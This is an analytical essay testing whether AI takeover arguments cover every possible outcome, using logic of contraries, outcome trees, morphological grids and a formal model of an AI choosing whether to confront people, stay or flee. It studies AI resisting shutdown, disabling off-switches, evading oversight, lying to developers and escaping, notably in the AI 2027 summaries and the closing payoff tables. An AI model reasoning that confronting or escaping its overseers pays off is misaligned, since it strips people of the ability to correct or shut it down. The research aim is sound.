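# Checking whether AI takeover arguments consider every outcome

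## What takeover arguments claim and when a list of outcomes is complete

An AI takeover happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against the will of the people who had it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than fifteen years about how likely this is. They have mostly considered misaligned AI, which has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Much of the disagreement is about technical questions, such as how hard it is to give an AI the goals one intends.

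Anyone who predicts what a powerful AI would do to people works from a list of possible outcomes, whether or not they write it down. Someone who argues that an AI will conquer people because they cannot shut it down is working from a list of two outcomes, in which either people shut the AI down or it conquers them. If a third outcome is possible, the conclusion does not follow.

### The standard argument

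Versions of the takeover argument differ in length and wording, but most of them share five steps:

1. AI systems become better than the best people at work that brings power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. These systems make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals.
3. Some of their goals conflict with what people want.
4. Taking power from people would help the systems reach those goals, so they try to take it.
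5. People cannot stop them.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a longer version with six premises and a deadline of 2070. It concerns systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and "strategic awareness", meaning that their models of the world represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that (1) such systems become possible and affordable to build; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's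 long-term potential. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Other arguments have fewer steps. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reconstructs the case in three steps: superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed, its goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and so the future will very likely be bad. In Grace's version, the AI systems may destroy humanity quickly, or they may slowly gather power and resources until they control the future.

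Grace also describes how the world might look if a step in the argument failed. If AI systems turn out to be only loosely goal-directed, some might trade shares, direct traffic or try to make Walmart profitable, but none would try to remake the universe for the sake of its task. In that world, neither humans nor AI systems would have defeated the other.

### Why an AI would want power

Step 4 needs a reason why an AI built to raise a company's profits would also want power over people. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as survival and resources, are useful for very different goals. A machine can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it stops running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.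 In the book, Bostrom uses it to support the conclusion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine far more intelligent than people.

Later work has accepted part of this. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis. It supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds biases towards certain kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts a goal as convergent, roughly, if an agent with randomly drawn final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that, by this standard, there is some truth in the claim that power is convergent. But the claim often predicts little, because we cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what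 it wants. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Step 4 is therefore best supported for an AI that is already close to winning, and less well supported for an AI with several middling options.

An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. A takeover argument depends on the claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is stronger than the claim that power is useful or that agents tend to pursue it. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this stronger claim. The objection leaves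 open whether future AI systems will have anything like human scruples, which depends on how developers train them.

### Exhaustive and exclusive lists

A list of outcomes is exhaustive when at least one of them must happen, and exclusive when no two can happen together. A list can have one property without the other. Logicians since Aristotle have had names for the main cases involving pairs of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines contradictories as statements that cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and contraries as statements that cannot both be true but can both be false.

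"Shut down" and "not shut down" are contradictories, so one of them must be true of any AI. "Shut down" and "conquers" are contraries, which means they can't both be true of an AI at the same time but can both be false, as they are for every commercial chatbot now in service. One of Aristotle's examples is "every man is just" and "no man is just", which are both false if some men are just and others are not. Likewise, "everyone dies" and "no one dies" are both false if some people die and others live. The contradictory of "everyone dies" is "at least one person survives", which is a much weaker claim than "no one dies".

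| Pair | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down / not shut down | No | No | Contradictories |
| Shut down / conquers | No | Yes | Contraries |
| Kills everyone / enslaves everyone | No | Yes | Contraries |
| Kills some people / enslaves some people | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The answers apply to a single moment. Over a thousand years, an AI could conquer the world and people could later switch it off, so a list of outcomes needs a time horizon, meaning the period it covers.

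A false dilemma is an argument that treats two options as the only ones when a third is possible. It usually arises from mistaking contraries for contradictories. *Two is a Small Number* (Govier 2007) calls this mistake the error of contrariety and gives "winners or losers" as one example. Govier counts six ways a dichotomy can be false. The two options may leave out a middle, may overlap, or may do both. Their terms may be too unclear to sort cases, which is a danger for any list that contains the word "control". The scale may not apply to a case at all. For example, Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, and it makes little sense to ask whether that machine would win or lose a struggle with humanity. Finally, the answer may not exist yet, as with a point of law on which no court has ruled.

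The mistake is easy to miss because the rest of the reasoning is often valid. For example, someone might argue that either the AI conquers or people shut it down, that people cannot shut it down, and that the AI therefore conquers. This is a disjunctive syllogism, a valid form, so true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The error is in the "or" premise. *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* (Tomić, 2021) distinguishes the false statement, called a false dichotomy, from the faulty argument that uses it. Under that distinction, this example would be an unsound disjunctive syllogism. The paper reserves "false dilemma" for a different form of argument, though many textbooks use one name for both. The broader usage is harmless for takeover arguments because both errors are fixed by looking for outcomes that the "or" premise leaves out.

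Replacing one outcome in a pair with the negation of the other always makes the pair exhaustive, but it also makes the pair less informative. For example, "not shut down" covers both an AI that handles customer service and one that rules the world.

### Two pairs in takeover arguments

Short versions of the takeover argument tend to consider two pairs of outcomes. One pair covers what the AI does (it conquers or is shut down), and the other covers what happens to everyone else if the AI wins (it kills people or enslaves them).

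"Conquer or be shut down" combines steps 4 and 5 into one choice. The reasoning is that people intend to keep control of the AI they build, that an AI cannot reach its goals once they switch it off, and that it must therefore remove their ability to do so. Cappelen and colleagues make the first part of this case when they argue that even an AI with no interest in people may resist human attempts to control it. Whether resistance has to go as far as conquest is a separate question, which formal models of conflict can test. Carlsmith's long version does not contain this dilemma, which appears when somebody shortens the argument. He distinguishes power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking that disempowers nearly everyone, which allows for a future in which an AI does enormous harm and people remain in charge.

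Something similar happens with "kill or enslave". Tarsney lists several reasons why a superhuman AI that wants power might be catastrophic. People's loss of power could itself be the catastrophe. The AI's final goals could be ruinous, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its means of securing power could be ruinous, "like wiping us out or enslaving us" so that people can never threaten it. Tarsney offers killing and enslavement as examples, but without the word "like" they would read as a complete list.

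Together, the pairs allow three outcomes: people shut the AI down, it kills them, or it enslaves them. Only shutdown leaves anyone alive and free. Given that list, every plan except being able to switch the AI off looks hopeless, even before anyone examines the plans.

### Four end states behind the word "doom"

Writers on AI risk often give a figure for "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The figure means little until one knows what counts as doom. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four end states, which they judge over a few thousand years:

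- Extinction: human life ends completely.
- Near-extinction: the human population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy: AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- Loss of political control: AI systems govern humanity, but may still leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

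They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as existential risks, and say that humanity "survives" only if it avoids all three. They don't count loss of political control. They add that readers can choose another definition, and that a stricter definition of doom will have a lower probability.

The choice affects comparisons between authors. If AI systems permanently seized the world's governments and then ruled mildly, Cappelen and colleagues would record that humanity survived. On a natural reading of Carlsmith's fifth premise, nearly all of humanity would have been permanently disempowered, and only the sixth premise, that this is a catastrophe, would remain in dispute. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report very different probabilities of doom.

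The four states can overlap. If only a few thousand people survived, and an AI kept them in a reserve and allowed them no real choices, the outcome would be both near-extinction and loss of autonomy. Anyone adding up the probabilities would have to decide where to count it. The four states also don't cover every disaster. If an AI killed fifty million people and the survivors then switched it off for good, the result would be none of the four. Cappelen and colleagues use a separate word, "catastrophe", for cases in which AI kills millions or more.

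"Kill or enslave" leaves out one of the four states in this scheme, in which people live under AI rule but still run their own lives. Killing leads to extinction or near-extinction, and enslavement is a loss of autonomy. The omitted state is the only one that Cappelen and colleagues count as survival.

### Why both sides need a complete list

Leaving a safe outcome off the list inflates the estimated risk. Suppose someone believes a misaligned AI will either be shut down or destroy humanity. If they give shutdown a 60% chance (the numbers here are invented), they have to give destruction the other 40%. But if there is a 15% chance that neither happens, and the figure for shutdown is right, the chance of destruction is 25%.

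Leaving out a bad outcome hides risk in the same way. Someone who lists only takeover and safe human control, and gives takeover 10%, will report a 90% chance of safety. Part of that 90% may belong to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over work and decisions to AI step by step until they can no longer shape their future, even though no AI seized power.

A method's default outcome determines which error it is likely to produce. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that people debating AI and existential risk usually assume humanity will continue and then ask how probable a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues instead invite a decision-maker to start from destruction and look for ways out. Any outcome missing from the list is counted as the default, so the usual approach treats an unforeseen catastrophe as survival,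 while theirs treats an unlisted way of surviving as destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues name four survival stories: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. Their estimate of P(doom) is the chance that all four fail, so it is too high if there is a fifth. They call the four the main paths. They also discuss several edge cases, such as misaligned AI systems that hold one another in check, and treat most of them as special cases of the four. They think it helps to start from destruction, because sceptics must then explain how humanity would survive instead of only criticising stories of disaster.

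But the default needs a defence. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not substantiated the claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, they return to their earlier challenges, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with those of people. Conflicting goals are step 3 of the standard argument, and to get from there to destruction one still has to rule out every other way such a conflict could end.

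## How to find a hidden either/or and replace it with a complete list

The point where an argument leaves out a possible outcome is often hard to find, because the text may not contain the word "or". The search takes four steps:

1. Write the argument as "A or B". For example, "if people don't shut the AI down, it will conquer them" amounts to "people shut the AI down or it conquers them". Sentences with "unless", "the only way" or "has no choice but to" usually convert in the same way.
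2. Ask what would make A and B both false, and describe one such case concretely. If no such case is possible, A and B cover everything and the choice is sound.
3. Find where the argument narrowed the options: in the actors, the actions open to them, the end states or the time horizon.
4. Replace the pair with a list that covers every case.

An argument has too few actors if its only parties are humanity and AI, because there may be many governments and several AI systems with different goals. It has too few actions if it includes an AI fighting or submitting but not hiding, bargaining or copying itself elsewhere. It has too few end states if one word, such as "conquer", covers both extinction and life under a mild AI government. Its time horizon is too short if it leaves out changes that could happen after a struggle ends.

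### Does AI power mean human powerlessness?

The claim that people will become powerless if AI systems become powerful means that either AI systems stay weak or people lose their power. This leaves out a world where AI systems and people are both powerful. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines whether the growth of AI power would rule out such a world. A takeover leaves people without power by definition, so the open question is whether AI systems that gain a great deal of power must eventually take over.

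Bales reconstructs a simple argument with two premises: whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and AI systems will gain power. The conclusion is that others, probably including people, will lose power.

"Power" has two meanings here. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and holding it illegitimately always leaves someone else worse off. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one person can gain it without making anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of healthy life. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, since money and computers can be useful without giving their owner control over other people. The conclusion does not follow, because "one party's gain is another's loss" is true of illegitimate power-over, while "AI systems will gain power"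 is a claim about power-to.

Bales then repairs the argument in two ways. AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Or they might take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that harm people, without trying to control anyone. What people would lose also varies, and Bales separates three losses:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
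- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and otherwise build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Most writers on takeover have disenfranchisement in mind, which can happen without incapacitation. Bales describes a future in which AI systems build a civilisation across the Milky Way while people keep most of Earth's resources. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, but life on Earth could go well. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons that made an attack too risky. Bales leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment.

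How much people lose depends largely on the scope of the AI's goals. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share trade in the next minute has little reason to take over the world, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, has a reason to take every resource it can and to treat even minor human interference as a threat.

Domination also depends on an AI's abilities. An AI has a reason to control people only if it is strong enough to overpower them but still wants their labour or fears their interference. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that we can assume it exists, because any system able to control humanity may be too capable to need to. People might still be unsafe outside that range, since an AI seeking resources could harm them without controlling them.

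Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue very broad goals without limit, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. The original either/or hid those assumptions by treating a gain for AI and a loss for people as a single event.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

A scenario with two endings is easy to misread as a list of two outcomes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose best AI develops its own goals and starts working against its makers. Researchers find that the AI has been lying to them, and OpenBrain must decide whether to carry on or go back to a less capable model.

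If OpenBrain carries on, the AI spreads through the government and the armed forces, directs the building of a robot economy and kills everyone with a bioweapon. If OpenBrain slows down, outside researchers help it build a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee then holds power over humanity's future and uses it in a way that is largely good for the world.

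The company's decision is a true either/or, because the company either carries on or doesn't. But each ending is only one of many things that could follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as "one of many possible futures". They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, sum up the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is a fair summary of the two stories, but it would be a false dichotomy as a forecast.

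The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* contains a counterexample to "conquer or be shut down". In it, China has a misaligned superintelligence that is weaker than the American one, and the United States offers it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. China's AI neither conquers anyone nor gets shut down.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists and escapes. It allies itself with a misaligned Chinese AI and gains a foothold in more than a dozen countries. The two systems put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they make a deal with an American AI that is loyal to people. They agree to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

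*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, says the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. A single coherent story about a deal is enough to show that a list of two outcomes was incomplete, though it doesn't show that a deal is likely. The new scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, and Kokotajlo finds its course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

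Other scenarios change the speed of development. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay and considers it plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposed deal involves a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and let outsiders check their work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which AI reaches technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent. Progress in 2026 has outpaced that scenario's timeline, but AI could still plateau at a higher level.

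The same search works on longer lists. *AI 2027* also predicts that the race between countries will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". None of these would happen if no country gained a decisive lead and the rivals continued to coexist.

### A tree of yes/no questions

Adding a third outcome to a list of two does not guarantee that the list is complete, because there may be a fourth. One way to guarantee completeness is to divide the possibilities with yes/no questions. For example, asking whether anyone intended an event leaves no gap, because either someone did or no one did. If every later question also covers all the cases that reach it, the final categories cover everything. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure they want to avoid and branches on conditions such as whether a given part is working.

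Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, apply this approach to "omnicide", in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill lies behind the event. If so, they ask who held it. This gives five categories, each with a story:

| Whose intent to kill? | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Machines dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
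| States | Automated border defences set off a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out |
| AI systems | Two AI systems win a war, rule the survivors and later use them as raw material |

Critch and Tsimerman say that the categories are exhaustive. The question about intent certainly is, because its answer is either yes or no. The question about who had that intent has four possible answers, so it is exhaustive only if states, institutions, individuals and AI systems include everyone who could have it. In their story, "individuals" means a relatively small group, which leaves no obvious place for a leaderless movement of millions. Changing "individuals" to "any other people" would include such a movement.

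The categories can overlap, for example when a government and an AI both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman suggest making them exclusive by putting each event in the first category that fits. This works, but each category's total then depends on the order. A joint plan counts as killing by a state because states come before AI in the list, and it would count as killing by AI if AI came first. Anyone who quotes a probability of "omnicide by AI" from such a tree has to give the order too.

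Some cases also need judgement. If someone sets out to kill part of the population and almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman count the whole event as intentional. In their starvation story, machines kill human protesters "as pests", but most people die of hunger, so the event still counts as unintentional.

A tree covers only the condition it starts from. Critch and Tsimerman set aside extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, along with every harm short of omnicide. Preventing all five kinds of killing is therefore necessary for human survival but not sufficient. Their tree also leaves out an AI that takes power and lets people live, so it can't be used to check whether "kill or enslave" covers every outcome.

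An earlier tree covers all harms that AI does to whole societies. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask up to five questions about the people who made the technology:

1. Is one group mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
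4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Types 2 to 6 make sense only when the technology has identifiable creators with expectations and intentions. Critch and Russell point out that a 2015 taxonomy was incomplete because it assumed that an AI's creators shared one intention. There may be no shared intention when many systems with different purposes interact. They keep Type 1 to guard against such gaps. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

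Type 1 serves much the same purpose as a residual, the "anything else" entry that a complete list needs. It is more useful than a bare residual because it describes something to look for, namely harm that no particular group caused. The size of the residual is a separate problem.

A complete list is easy to make, but it may not be useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every case but is unhelpful. Their own tree has a milder version of this problem when applied to takeover arguments. An AI that overthrows humanity although its creators expected great benefits and little risk would be a Type 3 harm. So is an email assistant in one of the paper's stories that gradually teaches its users to distrust each other. That grouping might help a regulator who wants companies to test their products, but it doesn't help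 someone asking what an AI would do to people after taking over.

### A grid of independent questions

In a tree, earlier answers decide which questions come next, whereas a grid applies every question to every case, which makes unfamiliar combinations easier to notice. General morphological analysis uses this idea. You choose several dimensions of a problem, list the possible values of each, and consider all the combinations. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives a five-dimension example about how well Swedish rescue services can handle accidents with hazardous materials. Multiplying the number of values in each dimension gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations.

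The grid below describes the world a hundred years from now. Its columns are independent lists, so the entries in a row do not belong together.

| Who holds power over Earth | How that came about | People's condition | Powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with power spread among many groups | No change from today | Nobody is alive | Some on Earth |
| A small group of people | Against the will of those who had power | Alive, but most cannot run their own lives | None on Earth |
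| One AI, or several acting as one | Any other way | Alive, and most can run their own lives | |
| Several rival AI systems | | | |
| Any other arrangement, such as shared power or nobody in charge | | | |

Each column has to be exhaustive, or the grid will have a gap. The last entry in the first column covers whatever the other four leave out. The second column comes from two yes/no questions: whether the distribution of power has changed, and if so, whether the change was against the will of those who had power.

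The grid has 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 cells, many of which are impossible. Larger grids have too many cells to check one at a time, so analysts check pairs of values instead. If two values cannot occur together, the analysts remove every cell that contains both. This takes 61 checks for the grid above and only 144 for Ritchey's 768 combinations.

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair: the values contradict each other, they conflict with what we know about the world, or we find the combination undesirable. The third reason is useful for planning but has no place in a forecast, because an outcome can be unacceptable and still happen. Three rules based on the other two reasons cut the grid roughly in half:

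- If nobody is alive, people cannot hold power. This follows from logic and removes 12 cells.
- "No change from today" fits only with power spread among many groups of people, since that is roughly the situation now. This also follows from logic and removes another 22.
- If AI systems rule Earth, at least some of them are on Earth. This removes another 12, but it is a judgement about the world, because an AI could conceivably rule from orbit by threats alone.

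That leaves 44 cells. Recording which rules are judgements lets someone who disagrees with one restore the cells it removed. Ritchey also warns that unnecessary constraints can remove possible combinations.

Here is where some familiar outcomes fall:

| Outcome | Who holds power | How | People | AI on Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | One AI | Against their will | Nobody alive | Yes |
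| AI enslaves people | One AI | Against their will | Alive, not free | Yes |
| People shut AI down in time | Many groups of people | No change | Alive, free | No |
| AI seizes power and rules mildly | One AI | Against their will | Alive, free | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and leaves | Nobody | Against their will | Nobody alive | No |
| People and AI share power by agreement | Shared | Any other way | Alive, free | Yes |
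| A small group uses AI to seize power | A few people | Against their will | Alive, not free | Yes |
| People gradually hand over power to competing AI systems | Several AI systems | Any other way | Alive, free or not | Yes |

The short takeover argument covers only the top three rows. The race ending of *AI 2027* belongs with "AI kills everyone". The table has no row for the slowdown ending, in which a small group holds power but people are alive and free.

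A grid can cover every outcome and still put different outcomes in the same cell. For example, there would be no powerful AI on Earth if people switched it off, if it left for space, or if nobody ever built it, so all three outcomes could fall into one cell. Splitting "none on Earth" into "elsewhere" and "nowhere" would separate the AI leaving from the other two outcomes and raise the total to 135 cells. Similarly, "alive" covers both a world of eight billion people and a world of a few thousand.

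Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* applies this technique to external threats to Norway. The dimensions are actor, goal, method and means. After removing impossible combinations, Johansen arrives at six classes of scenario, from strategic attack to crime.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) uses a grid for long-range futures. The researchers asked Claude, an AI model, for arguments about whether each pair of values was consistent, then scored the pairs themselves from 0 to 3 and kept only those scored 2 or 3. This is a sensible way to get a manageable set of scenarios, but it removes pairs scored 1, which have low consistency but are not impossible. A complete list can drop only the pairs scored 0, and must put any others it omits into a residual category.

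One project has applied the method to AI itself. Its survey form, *Instructions*, describes a model meant to cover the full range of paths AI development could take. Each dimension has three conditions, so the AI paradigm, for example, can be the current one, a new one or a hybrid. Respondents rate how plausible each condition is and how much impact it would have. The project aims to draw attention to neglected risks, such as the erosion of values and chains of failures around the world. Ratings of single conditions cannot show which combinations are possible, so the combinations still need a pairwise check.

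### Which outcomes deserve their own entry

Forty-four cells are too many to estimate or plan for one by one. An outcome gets its own entry if it is distinct, reachable, stable and relevant to a decision. Outcomes that don't qualify because they are hard to reach or too minor to matter go into the residual entry, so the list stays complete.

An outcome is distinct if it differs from the others in substance, not just wording. "A benevolent AI government" and "an AI that seizes power and rules mildly" may be the same future, described by an optimist and a pessimist. If so, people may count it twice when both are listed.

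An outcome is reachable if there is a path to it from the present on which each actor can take the next step and has a reason to. This test applies to outcomes already on the list as well as to new ones. Enslavement, for example, is reachable only if an AI is at some point strong enough to control people and still has a use for them, which is why Bales's Goldilocks zone matters. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a similar weakness, since it needs a very capable misaligned AI to accept being switched off. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and the race ending as the only realistic path presented. Someone who accepts that criticism still has to look for endings that neither story contains.

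Which distinctions matter depends on who is using the list. One entry can cover departing AI systems heading for any star, because their destination changes nobody's plans. But the list should separate an AI leaving from people switching it off if a government is using it to decide how much to spend on reliable off switches.

Stability depends on the time horizon. Suppose people and a misaligned AI coexist under an arrangement that has a constant 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it lasts *T* years is 0.99^*T*, which is about 37% for a century.

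| Chance of failing each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If this coexistence has a 1% chance of ending each year, someone planning for the next decade should include it, because it would very probably last that long. Someone asking about the world in a thousand years can leave it out, since its chance of lasting until then is about 1 in 23,000.

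Some two-way splits are therefore defensible as claims about the long run. Someone might argue that humanity will eventually either keep or lose control for good, while accepting that many other arrangements are possible next year. This is right only if every mixed arrangement's yearly chance of failing stays above some minimum, and both "people in control" and "AI in control" are permanent once they arrive. Even then, the split doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

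The claim to examine is that the yearly chance of failure never falls below some minimum. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the arrangement has about an 82% chance of never failing. The risk might fall this way if the parties got better at enforcing their agreements. In the AI Futures Project's story about rival AI systems, the three systems that divide up space design a fourth to enforce the deal.

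Risk could also rise. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI killing people, the two winning systems keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained for as long as the economy needs them. Once robots can run the economy alone, the systems turn the survivors into building material and fuel. A list that covers only the first few years would record mild AI rule and miss the later extinction.

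Anyone who removes an unstable outcome from a list has to reassign its probability to the outcomes that could follow it. If coexistence has a 30% chance of arising (an invented figure) and, if it arises, a 63% chance of failing within a century, about 19 percentage points go to the outcomes that follow the failure. Dividing those points between human control, AI control and extinction requires knowing how coexistence is likely to fail.

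## Testing the claim that an AI must conquer or be shut down

A formal model of a conflict has to list the moves open to each side, so a missing move is easier to find there than in prose. Two models published in 2026 give an AI only two moves. In the first, the AI either confronts people or accepts the risk that they will shut it down. In the second, it either attacks people or ignores them. In both models, conflict occurs under a wide range of assumptions, but the result can change if the AI has a third move.

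### Confront or stay

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward *r* for each time step it keeps working. While it remains under human control, people shut it down with probability *p* in each step, after which it earns nothing. At any point the AI can instead confront people, which can mean disabling the off-switch, evading oversight or using force. Confrontation subtracts a one-time amount *C* from its reward and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

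The AI values later rewards less than earlier ones. A reward one step away is worth *γ* times as much as the same reward now, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. The AI is more patient when *γ* is closer to 1.

An AI that stays collects *r* now, *r* in the next step if it is still running, and so on. Its expected total is *r* + *γ*(1 − *p*)*r* + *γ*²(1 − *p*)²*r* + …, which adds up to:

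Value of staying = *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

An AI that confronts people immediately gives up the first step's reward, pays *C*, and collects *r* in every later step:

Value of confronting = *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying is worth about 50.25*r* and confronting is worth 99*r* − *C*. Confronting is therefore better if the loss it causes, *C*, is less than 48.75*r*, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. The limit is lower for less patient systems. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, it is about 3.7 steps' worth. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is better even when the risk of shutdown is 50% per step and confronting causes no loss.

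This model's assumptions allow only two outcomes, conquest or shutdown. The risk of shutdown is the same at every step, so people are certain to eventually shut down an AI that never confronts them. An AI that does confront them always wins. We can therefore use the model to work out which outcome an AI would prefer, but not to test whether other outcomes are possible.

Saklakov also claims more generally that a misaligned AI has an incentive to confront people for almost any reward function. The proof relies on a 2021 result by Turner and colleagues, who showed that in many environments the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. This result supports the claim only if confronting people is the only way to avoid shutdown. Saklakov's worked examples also include misaligned systems that do better by not confronting people, such as a patient one for which confrontation carries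 a penalty of 50*r*. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to try it if the downsides are larger.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest a more modest conclusion, that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. An AI could keep people from pressing the button by hiding its faults or making itself popular, neither of which would give it power over the world.

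### What changes when the assumptions do

The numbers from here on are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose confronting people lowers the AI's payoff by 20*r*. With Saklakov's other assumptions unchanged, confronting is worth 79*r* and staying about 50.25*r*, so the AI confronts.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, and a failed attempt carries the same 20*r* penalty and ends in shutdown, its value is 0.7 × 99*r* − 20*r* = 49.3*r*, so staying is slightly better. The AI needs a chance of success of about 71% for confrontation to be the better choice.

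People can also make staying more attractive. If they cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, staying is worth about 91*r*, which is more than the AI gets from a confrontation it is certain to win. The two options have equal value when the risk is about 0.27% per step.

Now suppose the AI can also leave for somewhere people can't reach it. If leaving uses up 10*r* of reward and the AI keeps 95% of its reward in every later step, leaving is worth 0.95 × 99*r* − 10*r*, or about 84*r*, which is more than either of the original moves. If people can still pursue the AI, with a 0.1% chance per step of finding and destroying it, the value of leaving falls to about 75.5*r* and leaving is no longer the best option.

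| Assumptions | Stay | Confront | Leave | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confronting costs 20*r* and always succeeds | 50.25*r* | 79*r* | Not possible | Confront |
| Confronting succeeds 70% of the time | 50.25*r* | 49.3*r* | Not possible | Stay |
| Risk of shutdown falls to 0.1% | 91*r* | 79*r* | Not possible | Stay |
| The AI can leave safely | 50.25*r* | 79*r* | 84*r* | Leave |
| The AI can leave, but people may pursue it | 50.25*r* | 79*r* | 75.5*r* | Confront |

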